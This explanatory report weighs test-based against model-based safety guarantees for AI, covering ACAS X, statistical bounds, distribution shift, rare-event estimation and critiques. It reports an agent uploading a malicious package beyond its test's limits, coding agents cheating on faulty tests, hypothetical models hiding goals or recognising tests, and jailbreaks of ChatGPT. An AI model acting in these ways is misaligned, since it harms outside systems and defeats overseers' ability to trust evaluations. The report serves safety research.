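# Can AI safety guarantees rest on large datasets or detailed world models?

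## What a safety guarantee rests on

A safety guarantee for an automated system is a claim that the system will avoid a named harm, or cause it no more often than a stated rate, together with the grounds for believing the claim. Makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have long had to meet such standards, and some AI researchers now want developers of powerful AI systems to meet them too. The grounds are hard to establish because developers collect their data and write their models of the world before a system goes into use, and the conditions it then meets may differ from both.

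### An example from aviation

ACAS X is software that warns airline pilots when another aircraft comes too close and advises them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led its development as a successor to TCAS, the system that large airliners have carried for decades. FlightGlobal reported that European Union law has let aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats carry one version, ACAS Xa, instead of TCAS since March 2025.

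The software works from a very large table. Before any flight, its developers computed a score for each possible advisory in each of millions of situations, working backwards in one-second steps from the moment the two aircraft would be closest. In flight, the computer looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score. Nobody can tell that such a table is safe by reading through it, but the FAA had two other arguments for its safety.

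One came from trials. According to the magazine Aerospace America, developers ran the software from 2011 onwards through millions of simulated encounters and 180,000 real ones recorded by radar stations near busy airports. Most of the testing has to be simulated because, as *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (2008) explains, a flight test can examine only a few situations. The trials led to an estimate that ACAS Xa cuts the risk of collision by about 98.5 percent compared with flying without any such system, while the best version of TCAS cuts it by 97 percent.

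The other argument was a proof. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) used equations for the motion of two aircraft to derive a "safe region" for each advisory, the set of relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. The team proved the regions correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. They then compared the regions with the table at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points, assuming a pilot who takes three seconds to react. At 97.7 percent of the points, either the table's advisory was safe or no other advisory would have helped. At the remaining 2.3 percent, some 15 billion points, a different advisory would have done better in the model.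 The team traced one such case largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers then began to improve.

The proof assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, that the sensors measure everything perfectly, and that the pilot begins to comply within five seconds, with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity's. Jeannin and colleagues justified the straight-line assumption by noting that most planes fly straight most of the time, but a pilot might well do something else in a near-collision. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, later dropped that assumption. They treated the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently, and proved that the first can always avoid a collision if the second stays within a fixed limit on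 acceleration. Some limit is necessary because no strategy can guarantee that an aircraft avoids an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

### Statistical and model-relative guarantees

A *statistical guarantee* is a bound on the failure rate, inferred from observed trials. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest case. If a driverless car covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below about one in a million miles (the exact bound is a little higher), as long as it stays in the same *operating domain*, the stated conditions in which its maker intends it to work. The advantage is that nobody has to understand why the car drives well, but the guarantee assumes that future miles will resemble those already driven.

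The proof supports a *model-relative guarantee*, which holds if the world behaves as a world model predicts. In this report, a *world model* is a description that predicts what happens in an environment after a given action. People can write one themselves, as Jeannin and colleagues did, or use machine learning to fit one to data, which produces a *learned model*. A proof about a world model can cover infinitely many situations that no one has tried, but it doesn't apply to situations the model leaves out.

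Dalrymple and colleagues use a formula to show how error in the model weakens the guarantee. If a proof covers *n* steps of operation and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system will satisfy its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 90 percent over a thousand steps and about 37 percent over ten thousand. The value of ε has to be established outside the proof, usually by observation.

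The two sorts of guarantee depend on each other more than their definitions suggest. A simulator needs some rule for generating encounters, so a count of simulated failures depends on a model of how aircraft meet.

Regulators of driverless cars now ask companies for the full argument that a vehicle is safe, which companies call a safety case. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, describes a safety case as a formal explanation, with evidence, of how a company determines that a vehicle is safe enough for public roads without a human driver. In June 2026 a United Nations body adopted the first global rules for such vehicles, which require rigorous testing, audited safety governance and continuous monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). A year earlier, Waymo (2025), which runs driverless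 taxis, wrote that the industry had no consensus on how to build a safety case.

### Distribution shift

Both guarantees weaken when the world changes and a system is used in conditions that differ from those in which people trained or tested it. This difference is called *distribution shift*.

The older aviation system, TCAS, provides a physical example. In 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on a collision course over Germany. TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. An air traffic controller had already told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they followed the controller. Both aircraft descended, and the collision killed all 71 people aboard. The advice was sound if both crews followed it, but the software had no adequate response when one did not. According to Aerospace America, changing that logic and satisfying regulators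 that the change was safe took nearly 15 years.

A recent example involves language-model agents, which are text-generating models that can run programs and use other tools. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in its cybersecurity tests. In each test an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software comes, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The company blames these unfamiliar conditions only partly, because it also judged the model reckless and biased in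 how it weighed the evidence that the internet was real. Its pre-release audits had found no sign of misalignment this severe, and it says that how to build tests that represent deployment is an open research problem.

Shift has several sources, which matter differently for a guarantee. Some shift happens by itself. For example, an autonomous vehicle can leave the conditions it was validated for when visibility worsens or road conditions exceed their expected limits (Zou, 2026, *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*). The equivalent for a software agent is drift in the interfaces of the external tools it calls, which *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the main mechanisms of shift.

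In other cases, using the system changes the world. *Performative Prediction* (2020) named this effect in machine learning and gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. If the bank charges those borrowers more interest, more of them default, and the data no longer match what the model was trained on. A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Developers choose θ to fit the old data, but deploying the model produces D(θ), for which θ is most likely no longer the best choice. Retraining changes the parameters, which changes the distribution again, so developers may have to keep retraining. They would like to find a model that is optimal for the distribution it produces.

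The million-mile test has the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars as they get used to them, in which case the earlier miles would no longer be evidence about later ones. They add in a footnote that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that conditions will shift.

An accurate test of agents working alone can be a poor guide to how they behave in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, where agents could see one another's earlier submissions, 94 percent cheated after the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4 percent when the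 record held only honest work. The model's weights were the same in every case. The size of the effect depends on the model, and one of those Vaid tested, Claude Opus 5.5, followed the rule every time.

An adversary can also cause distribution shift by searching for inputs that break the system instead of drawing them at random from the operating domain. A low average failure rate offers little protection against such a search. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, but Dalrymple and colleagues recount that users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

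A safety test that doesn't match real use can underestimate a system's safety. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that safety benchmarks usually present a threat at the start of a fresh session, whereas deployed agents work through a sequence of tasks. The agents in that study were least safe at the start and became safer after some ordinary work, so a benchmark of fresh sessions would underestimate their safety later in a session.

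### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of proposals to give AI systems model-relative guarantees like those Jeannin and colleagues sought for ACAS X. The proposals share three components.

The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* is a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification under the world model. In the aviation example, the equations of flight are the world model, and the specification is that the two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The theorem prover and the comparison against the table together form the verifier.

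A safety guarantee needs a world model because people want assurance about whether anyone will be hurt, which depends on how the world responds to a system's outputs. Without a world model, a verifier can check only how those outputs relate to the system's inputs, for instance that the ACAS X software always issues an advisory from its official list. The AI system itself can remain a black box, since the guarantee depends on the verifier's approval. The guarantee can be a proof of safety, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation.

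Under the definition, the model should also cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should be a *conservative model*, one whose predictions include everything that can happen, even if that makes their range wide. Because even a conservative model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a *runtime monitor*, which compares observations with the model's predictions while the system operates. If the two don't match, the monitor can shut the system down. Shutting down the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the car also needs a *fallback controller*, a simple and trusted one that takes over and brings the car to a safe state.

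Machine-learning researchers mostly use "world model" in another sense, to mean a simulator that an AI system learns and uses internally when it plans. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports no consensus among them on what such a model is or should predict. A learned simulator may predict well and still be a poor basis for a guarantee. Zou observes that it often leaves out the operating assumptions, bounds on uncertainty and safety constraints that a safety argument has to refer to.

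### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would give if it succeeded.

| Level | What serves as the world model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and in the way developers built the system. |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator. |
| 2 | A learned model that generates causal models, meaning explicit accounts of what causes what and how probably. People test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans made, such as those in the scientific literature. |
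| 3 | One or more causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have audited in full. |
| 4 | Models that come with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the basic laws of physics: simplified, but without leaving out anything that the laws allow. |
| 5 | Nothing. The safety specification must hold in every possible world. |

Both ends of the scale lack a world model, for opposite reasons. At Level 0 the system depends heavily on what the world is like, but nobody has written down how, so nobody can inspect that dependence or notice when it fails. Level 5 needs no world model because its specification holds in every possible world, so no distribution shift can make it fail. Few of the things people care about can be specified that way, though. For example, no aircraft software can ensure that two aircraft will avoid a collision in every possible world.

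Models in the middle of the scale can be hard to assign to a single level. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models of well-understood settings, including those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. The model in the 2015 ACAS X proof seems to fall short of that by the wording of the levels, because it leaves out turns, which real aircraft can make. A single system can also use models at different levels, such as rigorous models of its own sensors and much weaker ones of the people around it. For very complex surroundings such as the world economy, Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to write an accurate enough model by hand, and that a machine would then have to learn or generate it.

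### The positions in dispute

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give a strong guarantee, because inferences from tests hold only if deployment resembles the tests. They propose using an explicit world model instead. Critics object that the open world is too complex to model accurately enough. If both objections are right, a guarantee fails in deployment whether it depends on a huge dataset or a detailed model, though the same people seldom raise both. One reply is that a world model can be rough as long as it is conservative. Another is that open-ended environments can be modelled only by learning from data. The Shanghai team goes further, claiming that the diversity of physical experience in the training data limits how well any system can generalise. Other researchers look for constraints on a system's behaviour that require little data or modelling.

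## The case against guarantees built on large amounts of data

The simplest statistical guarantee comes from a run of trials without a failure. Such a run is good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones, and the main objection to relying on test data starts from this weakness.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability *p*, and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The probability of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would have produced a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

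(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. This is called the *3/n rule*.

A developer who tests a chatbot 10,000 times without a failure can therefore claim a failure rate of at most 3 in 10,000. If people then use the chatbot 100 million times a day, that rate would mean up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure.

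Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before AI developers did. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discussed the requirement that a critical airliner system have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By their analysis, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failing should put the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). To give even odds of another billion hours without a failure, the observer must already have watched the program run for a billion hours without one, which is more than 100,000 years.

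In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion with conventional statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They also considered a shortcut, in which developers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Using failure data from six real programs, they calculated that finding just the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even if the trend continued perfectly.

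Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The death rate for American drivers was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. The table shows how many miles a driverless fleet would have to drive to support three kinds of claim at 95 percent confidence.

| Claim about the driverless fleet | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than that of human drivers, if it has no failures at all in testing | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
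| Its rate is known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is lower than that of human drivers, if it is in fact 20 percent lower (with an 80 percent chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously by 2015. However, the hundred hypothetical cars could gather enough data in a month to support the simplest claim about crashes. The objection to test data therefore concerns rare failures, and is strongest when a single failure is a catastrophe.

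These calculations assume that nobody knows anything about the system before testing begins. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) replied that engineers usually know something from the design and from earlier verification. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor makes a limited statement of prior confidence, such as how likely the car is to meet its target. The method then gives the least favourable conclusion consistent with that statement and the test results. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), this could reduce the testing to a feasible amount if confidence is already fairly high.

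Much of the argument then has to rest on confidence held before testing. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who wants even odds that software will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand. That assessor has to believe more or less the whole claim before the test starts. The belief may be justified, but the justification has to come from something other than the test.

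A large set of trials may also provide less evidence than it appears to. A car's safety monitor may decide several times a second whether to intervene, and successive decisions concern nearly the same scene. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, say that independence is "only approximate, at best" for such decisions. They also studied logs that record that a monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. An assessor who reads such a log cautiously to allow for the missing detail can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

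### Why an update can restart the count

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* states that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software that the claim is about. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a repair can invalidate the old evidence, because it may introduce a new fault that could be worse than the old one by any amount. The only way they saw to become confident in the repaired program was to run it for a long time without a failure.

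The expected gain from a late repair may also be small. In a study of some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Removing one of those faults hardly lowers the failure rate, and a mistake made while removing it might raise the rate. The problem is worse for neural networks, because retraining can change a network's behaviour on any input, and the developer can't identify a part of the program that the update left unchanged.

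Developers don't always have to discard all their old test evidence when they change a vehicle or move it to a new environment. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference to both cases. The assessor states what is known about how the old and new failure rates are related, and that knowledge determines how much of the old evidence can be reused. An assessor who is confident that the new version is no worse than the old one can reuse a great deal, but the new tests are usually meant to find out whether it is worse.

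### What distribution shift adds to the bound

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that deployment presents the same mixture of situations as testing. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. If someone knows how much the two environments differ, though, a simple inequality limits how much less reliable the program can be in deployment than in testing.

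Let P be the distribution of situations in testing and Q the distribution in deployment. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of situations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no situations in common. Now take the set of situations in which the system fails. Its probability under P is the tested failure rate, and its probability under Q is the deployed failure rate. The two can't differ by more than the total variation distance, so

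deployed failure rate ≤ tested failure rate + total variation distance.

The inequality also holds for a system that fails only some of the time in a given situation, as long as its behavior in that situation is the same in deployment as in testing.

Suppose the tested failure rate is one in a million, and one in every thousand real uses is of a kind the tests never included. If nothing else has changed, the distance between the tested and actual mixtures of uses is 0.001, and the bound on the failure rate is 0.001001. About 99.9 percent of that bound comes from the shift in uses. At 100 million uses a day, the tested rate accounts for 100 possible failures and the shift for another 100,000. Further testing on the old mixture can reduce only the first of these numbers.

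This is the worst case, in which the system fails every time it meets the new kind of use. The system may well handle the new uses as safely as the old ones, but the tests provide no evidence either way, and an adversary will look for the uses it handles badly.

Small shifts between testing and deployment are also hard to detect. If a group of situations never occurs in testing but makes up a millionth of deployment, it adds at most a millionth to the distance between the two distributions. A developer would have to watch about a million real uses to expect to see one such situation. Showing that the shift is small enough to preserve a one-in-a-million guarantee can therefore take as much data as establishing the guarantee itself.

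### Learning from sparse failures

Developers of language models also have a more practical complaint, that real failures give them few examples to learn from. They could use such examples to improve both the training that teaches models which requests to refuse and the guardrails that many developers add, which are separate checks that allow or block what a model is about to do. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) observe in *LiSA* that most guardrails apply a general definition of harm fixed before deployment, but the right decision often depends on local rules. For example, sharing a client's insurance details with a coworker may be acceptable only if the coworker is authorised to see them. Developers learn about a guardrail's mistakes from occasional user reports, some of them wrong, and repeated retraining is often impractical.

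The LiSA system leaves the guardrail unchanged and gives it a memory of rules written in ordinary language. At the end of each day, another language model turns the reported mistakes into general rules. When similar cases have opposite correct answers, LiSA adds narrower rules for them. It also counts how many cases have supported and contradicted each general rule, and uses these counts to calculate a lower limit on the rule's accuracy with 95 percent confidence. LiSA gives the guardrail a general rule only if this limit is at least 0.55, which takes about five supporting cases if no cases contradict the rule.

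Kim and colleagues tested LiSA in simulated deployments of five or ten days, with 50 or 60 cases a day from three sets of privacy and agent-safety problems. The system received corrections only for the cases it got wrong. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls both when a guardrail allows harm and when it blocks legitimate work. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, as the guardrail, the average score on separate test cases rose from 0.818 to 0.962. When a fifth of the reports were mislabeled, LiSA reached 0.917. Without its evidence threshold it reached 0.854, because mistaken reports became general rules and made later decisions worse.

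A few hundred cases thus produced a large improvement, which suggests that making a guardrail safer doesn't always take huge amounts of data. A strong guarantee would take many more cases. LiSA's lower limit on the accuracy of a rule with no contradictions comes from the same equation as the 3/*n* rule, with one extra trial added, so a rule would need about 3,000 supporting cases in a row before that limit reached 99.9 percent. The test cases also came from the same problem sets as the reports, so the experiment didn't test whether the improvement carries over to other kinds of problem. Kim and colleagues caution that live reports may be delayed, correlated or systematically wrong, and that their mathematical results cover LiSA's components but not the whole system.

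### Arvan's argument that no amount of testing is enough

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, makes a much stronger objection to relying on data. He claims to have proved that safety testing can never show that a language model is aligned with human values. He published the argument in the journal *AI & Society* and summarises it in a Scientific American article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*.

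People can put a language model in a practically unlimited number of situations, but researchers can test only a finite number of them. Infinitely many rules of behaviour fit any finite set of test results but differ in untested situations. Arvan compares a model that has learned to tell humans the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until a set date, when it gains power over humanity, and to lie from then on. The two behave identically until that date, so no earlier test could tell them apart. He applies the same reasoning to research on a model's internal workings, since that evidence is also finite. He adds that a misaligned model has a motive to hide its goals until it can act on them. He concludes that people can make AI systems behave adequately only through policing, military force and social incentives, as they do with one another.

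An obvious objection is that Arvan's argument would count against all learning from experience. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the general problem in the 1950s with an invented colour, "grue". Roughly, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", yet nobody expects the next one to be blue. By Arvan's standard, engineers could never trust a bridge. His own remedy, policing, would fail that standard too, because it works only if people who have responded to incentives so far continue to do so.

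People can learn from finite evidence because they find some hypotheses far more plausible than others before seeing any results. The implausible ones can be infinite in number and still have a very small total probability. For example, 1/2,000 + 1/4,000 + 1/8,000 and so on adds up to only 1/1,000. Arvan would therefore need to show that the misaligned possibilities are probable as well as numerous. His remark that a misaligned model would hide its goals is a start, but it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce one.

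Random sampling gives a second answer, which doesn't depend on prior plausibility. If a model lies in 1 percent of ordinary uses, the chance that it passes 10,000 tests drawn at random from those uses is less than one in 10⁴³. Passing the tests is therefore strong evidence that the model rarely misbehaves in the uses they sample, whichever of the infinitely many rules it has learned.

This answer doesn't cover Arvan's example, which concerns a situation that no test samples. No model has had power over humanity, so the tests and that situation have no overlap. The total variation distance between them is therefore 1, and the bound allows any failure rate. The comparison with bridges also fails here because a model, unlike a bridge, may recognise a test and behave differently. Arvan is right that good behaviour in tests puts no limit on the rate of failures whose trigger is absent from every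 test.

That conclusion is narrower than his, which rules out every kind of evidence. The limits of sampling behaviour don't apply to a proof, though a proof has to assume a model of the world. Knowing how a system works can also make one hypothesis much more plausible than another, as it does for bridges. How much researchers know about the workings of large language models is an empirical question, and the existence of infinitely many alternative hypotheses doesn't settle it.

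### Estimating failures too rare to observe

The 3/*n* rule uses only whether each trial ended in failure. A language model provides more information, because it writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. A developer with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely a given harmful reply is, even if the model never produces it during the test.

An experiment by Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, shows why such methods are needed. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models, without trying to bypass the training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. The figure for Olmo-3-7B, the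 safest of the five, rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue more generally that behaviour developers never see in testing is likely to become prominent at the scale of deployment.

Angell and colleagues estimate these probabilities by *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then sample replies from the altered model. They count each harmful reply as a fraction of a failure, in inverse proportion to how much the alteration raised its probability. A reply that the altered model is a hundred times as likely to give as the original counts as one hundredth of a failure. The results matched those of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas the 3/*n*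 rule requires 30,000 trials without a failure to support a limit that low.

The method assumes that the altered model readily produces every sort of harmful reply that the original might give. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model almost never gives a harmful reply that the original gives fairly often, that reply gets an enormous weight on the few occasions when it appears, so the estimate becomes unstable or collapses. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample only from the original and keep moving effort towards the unfinished replies that seem most likely to end in harm. Their method is efficient only if they can recognise those replies early.

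For still rarer events, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, break one improbable event into a chain of more probable steps. For example, nine steps that each have a one in ten probability have a combined probability of one in a billion. They tried to estimate how often a model would output a particular word or symbol next, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Earlier methods that searched through possible inputs often found none that triggered the event and so estimated its probability as zero, which a reader could mistake for perfect safety. The new method searches the model's internal activations instead. Its accuracy depends on a fitted description of what those activations normally look like. The models in the experiments also had only one to four layers, far fewer than models in commercial use.

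A precise estimate of the risk from one request may still be a poor guide to the risk in deployment. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A developer therefore also needs to know how the risk varies across all the requests people will make.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

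In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, forecast that variation from a small test. For each request, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply shows the behaviour they are worried about. Much of the risk in deployment often comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows.

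The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of requests scoring above ψ roughly follows a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*. The method fits this line to the ten highest test scores and extends it to the size of the deployment.

Suppose the riskiest request in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in a thousand has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. On the straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, so the riskiest request in 10,000 would have a probability of about one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60. A test of a thousand requests would probably produce no harmful reply, but its results would still predict a request that succeeds about once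 in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the method underestimated the worst request 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety guarantee, and the forecasts have no proven limit on their error.

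The method assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data, and that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. The experiments covered deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, while commercial models answer billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues didn't study distribution shift, and they note that adversaries may adapt their requests to the model.

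Adversarial testing tries to address that last problem by having a tester or an optimisation program search for inputs that make the system fail, instead of waiting for them to turn up. This is an efficient way to find faults to fix, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser may find failures too rare to matter in practice, and may miss real ones because it searches the wrong kind of input or stops too soon. If the search finds nothing, the developer can infer safety only by assuming that attackers will search no better.

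### Allowing for limited shift

A developer can also build an allowance for shift into the guarantee. The total variation bound does this if the distance is known, but it counts every new situation as a failure. A less pessimistic bound applies if no situation is more than *k* times as common in deployment as in testing. The deployed failure rate is then at most *k* times the tested rate. If the tested rate is one in a million and *k* is 10, the deployed rate is at most one in 100,000, or 1,000 failures a day at 100 million daily uses. The total variation bound in the earlier example allowed about 100,000 failures a day.

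The improvement depends on the strong assumption that the tests sampled every kind of situation that matters and that none will become more than *k* times as common in deployment. If a situation can occur in deployment but never could have occurred in testing, no value of *k* is large enough and the bound fails. The developer can't establish the assumption from test results alone. Someone has to say which situations the world can produce and roughly how often, which amounts to a simple model of the world.

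## The case against guarantees built on detailed world models

A proof can cover untested situations, but only if someone first describes how the world may behave in them. Critics of this approach doubt that anyone can write an accurate enough description of the settings where powerful AI could do the most harm, or that anyone could check it.

### Dickson's argument about the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argued that in the near term, formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, won't produce strong guarantees against the main threats from AI. He was responding to Dalrymple and colleagues and to *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), in which Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that machines such as drones and DNA synthesisers should operate only with a proof that they are safe.

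Dickson's first point is that proofs are about symbols, not about the world. His example is the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked its design with PropCheck, a program that explores every state a design can reach from permitted inputs. The check could rule out design errors, but it didn't cover the landing itself, and a short circuit or a faulty transistor could still have stopped the computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and programming errors account for about a fifth of the risk. Flawless software would therefore have lowered the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

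The machine in use may also differ from the one the proof describes. To confirm that a DNA synthesiser matches its proof, an inspector would have to look for manufacturing defects and hidden changes in its circuits. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer it runs on.

Dickson concludes that proofs can at best cover rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods. The ACAS X proof fits that description, since it covers a single encounter between two idealised aircraft. It was still useful, because it led the developers to a weakness in their table.

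Dickson also argues that the gravest threats are too complex to model. Suppose a company wants to prove that its DNA synthesiser will never make a virus that harms people. He says the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do is to simulate the virus and an entire human body for years. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single "minimal cell", which has about two billion atoms and is much simpler than a human cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if each were as simple as the minimal cell, a year in the life of one body would contain about 10¹⁸ times as much activity to simulate, before counting interactions between cells.

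Dickson thinks it would be even harder to predict whether a chatbot's reply will spread misinformation. The recipient might put the reply in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the modeller wouldn't know whose mind to model. Misinformation is also hard to define, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

Finally, even with a complete set of physical laws, we could predict nothing without first measuring the state of the world. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections and takes up 1.4 million gigabytes. People had checked only a few hundred of the cells by hand. Viren Jain, one of the scientists, thought it unlikely that an entire brain would be mapped in the next few decades. Dickson also doubts that AI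 will remove these obstacles before the threats arrive.

Some of the proposals make a weaker claim than the one Dickson attacks. He describes their goal as a failure rate of zero, but Dalrymple and colleagues also count an upper bound on the probability of harm as a guarantee. Tegmark and Omohundro did write that AI systems would make only biochemical designs that were provably safe for humans, and Dickson has a good objection to that goal. But a synthesiser could instead be restricted to a list of approved sequences. The proof would then have to show only that the machine keeps to the list, and nobody would have to simulate a human body. Biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and the machine couldn't make a new medicine until they had approved it.

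Dickson's argument is therefore most convincing when the safety specification refers directly to a harm, such as illness or deception, that depends on how human bodies or minds respond.

### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objected that a world model moves the safety problem elsewhere instead of solving it. Developers who prove that a system is safe under a model must still convince people that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would prefer them to spend their time on direct threat modelling, which means asking what they are worried about and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular program for testing software, and he was giving his personal views. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

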